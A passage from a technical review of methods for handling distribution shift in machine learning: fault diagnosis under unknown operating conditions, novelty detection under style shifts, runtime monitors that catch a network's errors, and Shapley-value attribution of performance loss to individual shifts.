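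Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold cannot account for unmeasured changes, such as background noise. The brushless-motor test included such noise, and the F1 score on that test was 90%.

### Adapting without a load measurement

Some machines have no torque sensor once they are in use. The method in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) needs torque measurements only during training. Unlike TARD and the cross-sensor method, it also needs labelled examples of each fault, but it can identify the type of fault.

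During training, one network extracts features from the sensor signals, a second uses them to identify the fault, and a third uses them to predict the torque. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, so that the features depend less on torque. Liu and colleagues gradually put more weight on removing torque information, because removing all of it could also remove signs of a fault. If a worn gear changes the vibration in much the same way as a heavier load, features that don't reflect the load may not reflect the wear either.

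In use, a fixed copy of the trained model labels each new sample and produces a torque-like number. A second copy learns from the sample only if the fixed model is at least 90% confident and this number is close to its average over the last 50 samples. The method thus assumes that the machine's state usually changes slowly.

The adaptive method was tested on a gearbox and a motor, each with three kinds of fault. Every test ran through three torque levels at a constant speed, starting with a healthy machine and introducing a fault halfway through. The method averaged 91.8% accuracy on the gearbox and 90.7% on the motor, compared with 81.5% and 81.0% for a model that did not adapt. The best competing method reached 88.1% and 86.1%.

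The first torque level contained only healthy data, so every mistake there was a false alarm. On the gearbox, the model without adaptation misclassified 26.5% of healthy samples as faults at this new torque, compared with 10.9% for the new method. Even the lower rate would be far too high for an alarm that acted on every sample. The tests also cover only a modest range of conditions. For example, Liu and colleagues count 15 Nm as outside the gearbox's training conditions, although the training data ran from 0 to 15 Nm.

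Some of the other adaptive methods did worse than no adaptation. For a motor bearing fault, a method that updated the whole network on every batch averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the fixed model. Its accuracy was 53% at the torque level where the fault appeared. A model that kept classifying the motor as healthy after the fault began would get about half of those samples right, so this may be another case in which the model adapted to the fault instead of detecting it.

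### New objects in a new style

Image detectors face the same problem when they should report unfamiliar content but ignore unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds or camera settings. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from brain scans. Every scan in one collection shows the skull, while processing may have removed it from the scans in another. A detector trained on healthy scans from the first collection can learn that healthy scans contain a skull, and it will then flag every scan in the second.

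The causal model has hidden variables for content (C) and environment (E). C produces the image's core features, and E produces its style features. Only the core features determine the correct label, normal or novel. A third hidden variable may influence both C and E, for example if one hospital supplies most of the healthy scans. Style then predicts the label in the training data without causing it.

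The method uses two kinds of artificial image to weaken this link. The first is a slightly changed copy of an image, with altered colours for example, that keeps the original's label. To make the second kind, a "novel" image, the researchers distort only the region that a pretrained network relies on most, so the image has the same style as the original but different content.

A pretrained teacher network learns to tell the normal images from the artificial novel ones, with only its last layer being trained. A student network learns to match the teacher on normal images and to differ from it on novel ones. The detector's score is how much the two networks differ.

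The new method's AUROC, averaged over 12 pairs of datasets, was 88.3% in the familiar style and 76.6% in the new one. The best averages among the ten other methods were 83.2% and 63.9%. For brain tumours, the new method scored 98.2% and 79.0%, while one competitor fell from 98.6% to 43.7%, which is worse than chance, when the scans changed.

The method needs no environment labels, but its designers still decide what counts as style. An image with slightly altered colours keeps the label "normal", which would be a mistake if the task were to find discoloured fruit. Similarly, a detector that ignores lighting can't raise an alarm when a driving network's input changes from day to night. Mirzaei and colleagues also prove an error bound that gets worse as the artificial novelties become less like the real ones.

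### Detecting shifts or detecting errors

Rainey and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar inputs lead to errors. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with a lot of added noise, then tested the networks on clean simulated images, real radar images, and real images taken from a steeper angle. A separate detector flagged an image if its features were too far from those of the nearest training image. Its threshold flagged 1% of the training data. The table shows two of the networks they examined in detail.

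| Test images | Network | Flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean simulated | B | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| Real, similar angle | B | 30% | 69% | 85% |
| Real, steeper angle | B | 89% | 68% | 62% |
| Real, steeper angle | A | 88% | 25% | 36% |

Rejecting every flagged clean image would have discarded 1,238 images, about 1,135 of which network B had classified correctly. At the steeper angle, the detector flagged almost the same share of images for both networks, although B was right far more often than A. These results come from one detection method and only 114 steep-angle images. The alarm was more informative on real images from a similar angle, where all four networks studied were less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones.

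Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the main network's errors. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the "model scope" is the set of inputs for which

f(x) = Ω(x)

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set depends on the network, so two networks trained on the same images may need different monitors.

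One criticism of "OOD" as a detection target is that it is too vague. As photographs were made gradually brighter, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point separating familiar images from OOD ones. Suppose we count images as OOD from the first increase in brightness and build a perfect detector for them. On 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 at that first level, it would have an AUROC of 100% and catch the network's 196 errors on the brightened images. But it would also reject 804 correct answers and miss all 63 errors on the ordinary images.

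Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors. They also built better monitors by removing the training images that the network had misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by whether they catch the network's errors, and notes that OOD research treats training data as normal even though the network usually misclassifies some of it.

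Guérin and colleagues propose the standard for evaluation, where labelled data is available. Nobody can observe these errors while the system is running, because computing Ω(x) requires the correct answer, which the car doesn't have. A monitor can still use any signal in operation. The standard is harder to apply to conditions that nobody has tested. A monitor that catches 90% of errors in light rain may not catch as many in heavy rain, and checking this takes labelled images of heavy rain. Dario and colleagues add that errors on inputs that look normal are hard to find in advance.

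Because a monitor cannot observe the model's error directly, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal representation instead. It treats an input as outside the model's scope when that representation lacks the meaningful features that the final layer normally relies on. It recommends discarding the prediction in that case, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. Like the runway experiment's model monitor, this check tests for a likely cause of errors, so it can still reject correct answers or miss wrong ones.

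### How much each shift contributes to the errors

Once labelled data from the new conditions is available, engineers can measure how much each shift lowered the network's performance. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this using Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among several contributors. They point out that many shifts have no effect on performance and some improve it.

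Suppose a network's error rate is 5% in training conditions, 10% if only rainfall shifts, 7% if only lighting shifts and 20% if both do. The total increase is 15 percentage points. Rainfall adds 5 points if it shifts first and 13 if it shifts second, so its share of the increase is the average, 9 points. Lighting adds 2 or 10 points, so its share is 6. With more factors, the method averages over every order in which they could shift.

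Shifts of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. In the earlier shift of 4.5 nats, a factor X moves from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1). Suppose the correct answer remains X plus noise. If a model predicts φX, the shift increases its average squared error by 9(1 − φ)². With φ = 0.5, the increase is 2.25. With φ = 1, the model has learned the right relationship and its error does not increase.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, with some older patients removed, and evaluated it in the South. The shift in age accounted for 29.5% of the increase in error. Adding data from older Midwestern patients reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

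The method needs a diagram of which variables influence which others, and it assumes that all of them have been measured. It reweights the training examples to estimate the error when only some factors shift, so, like the weighting methods described earlier, it cannot handle values that do not appear in the training data. Engineers would have to test the network in heavier rain to learn its error rate at 60% precipitation.
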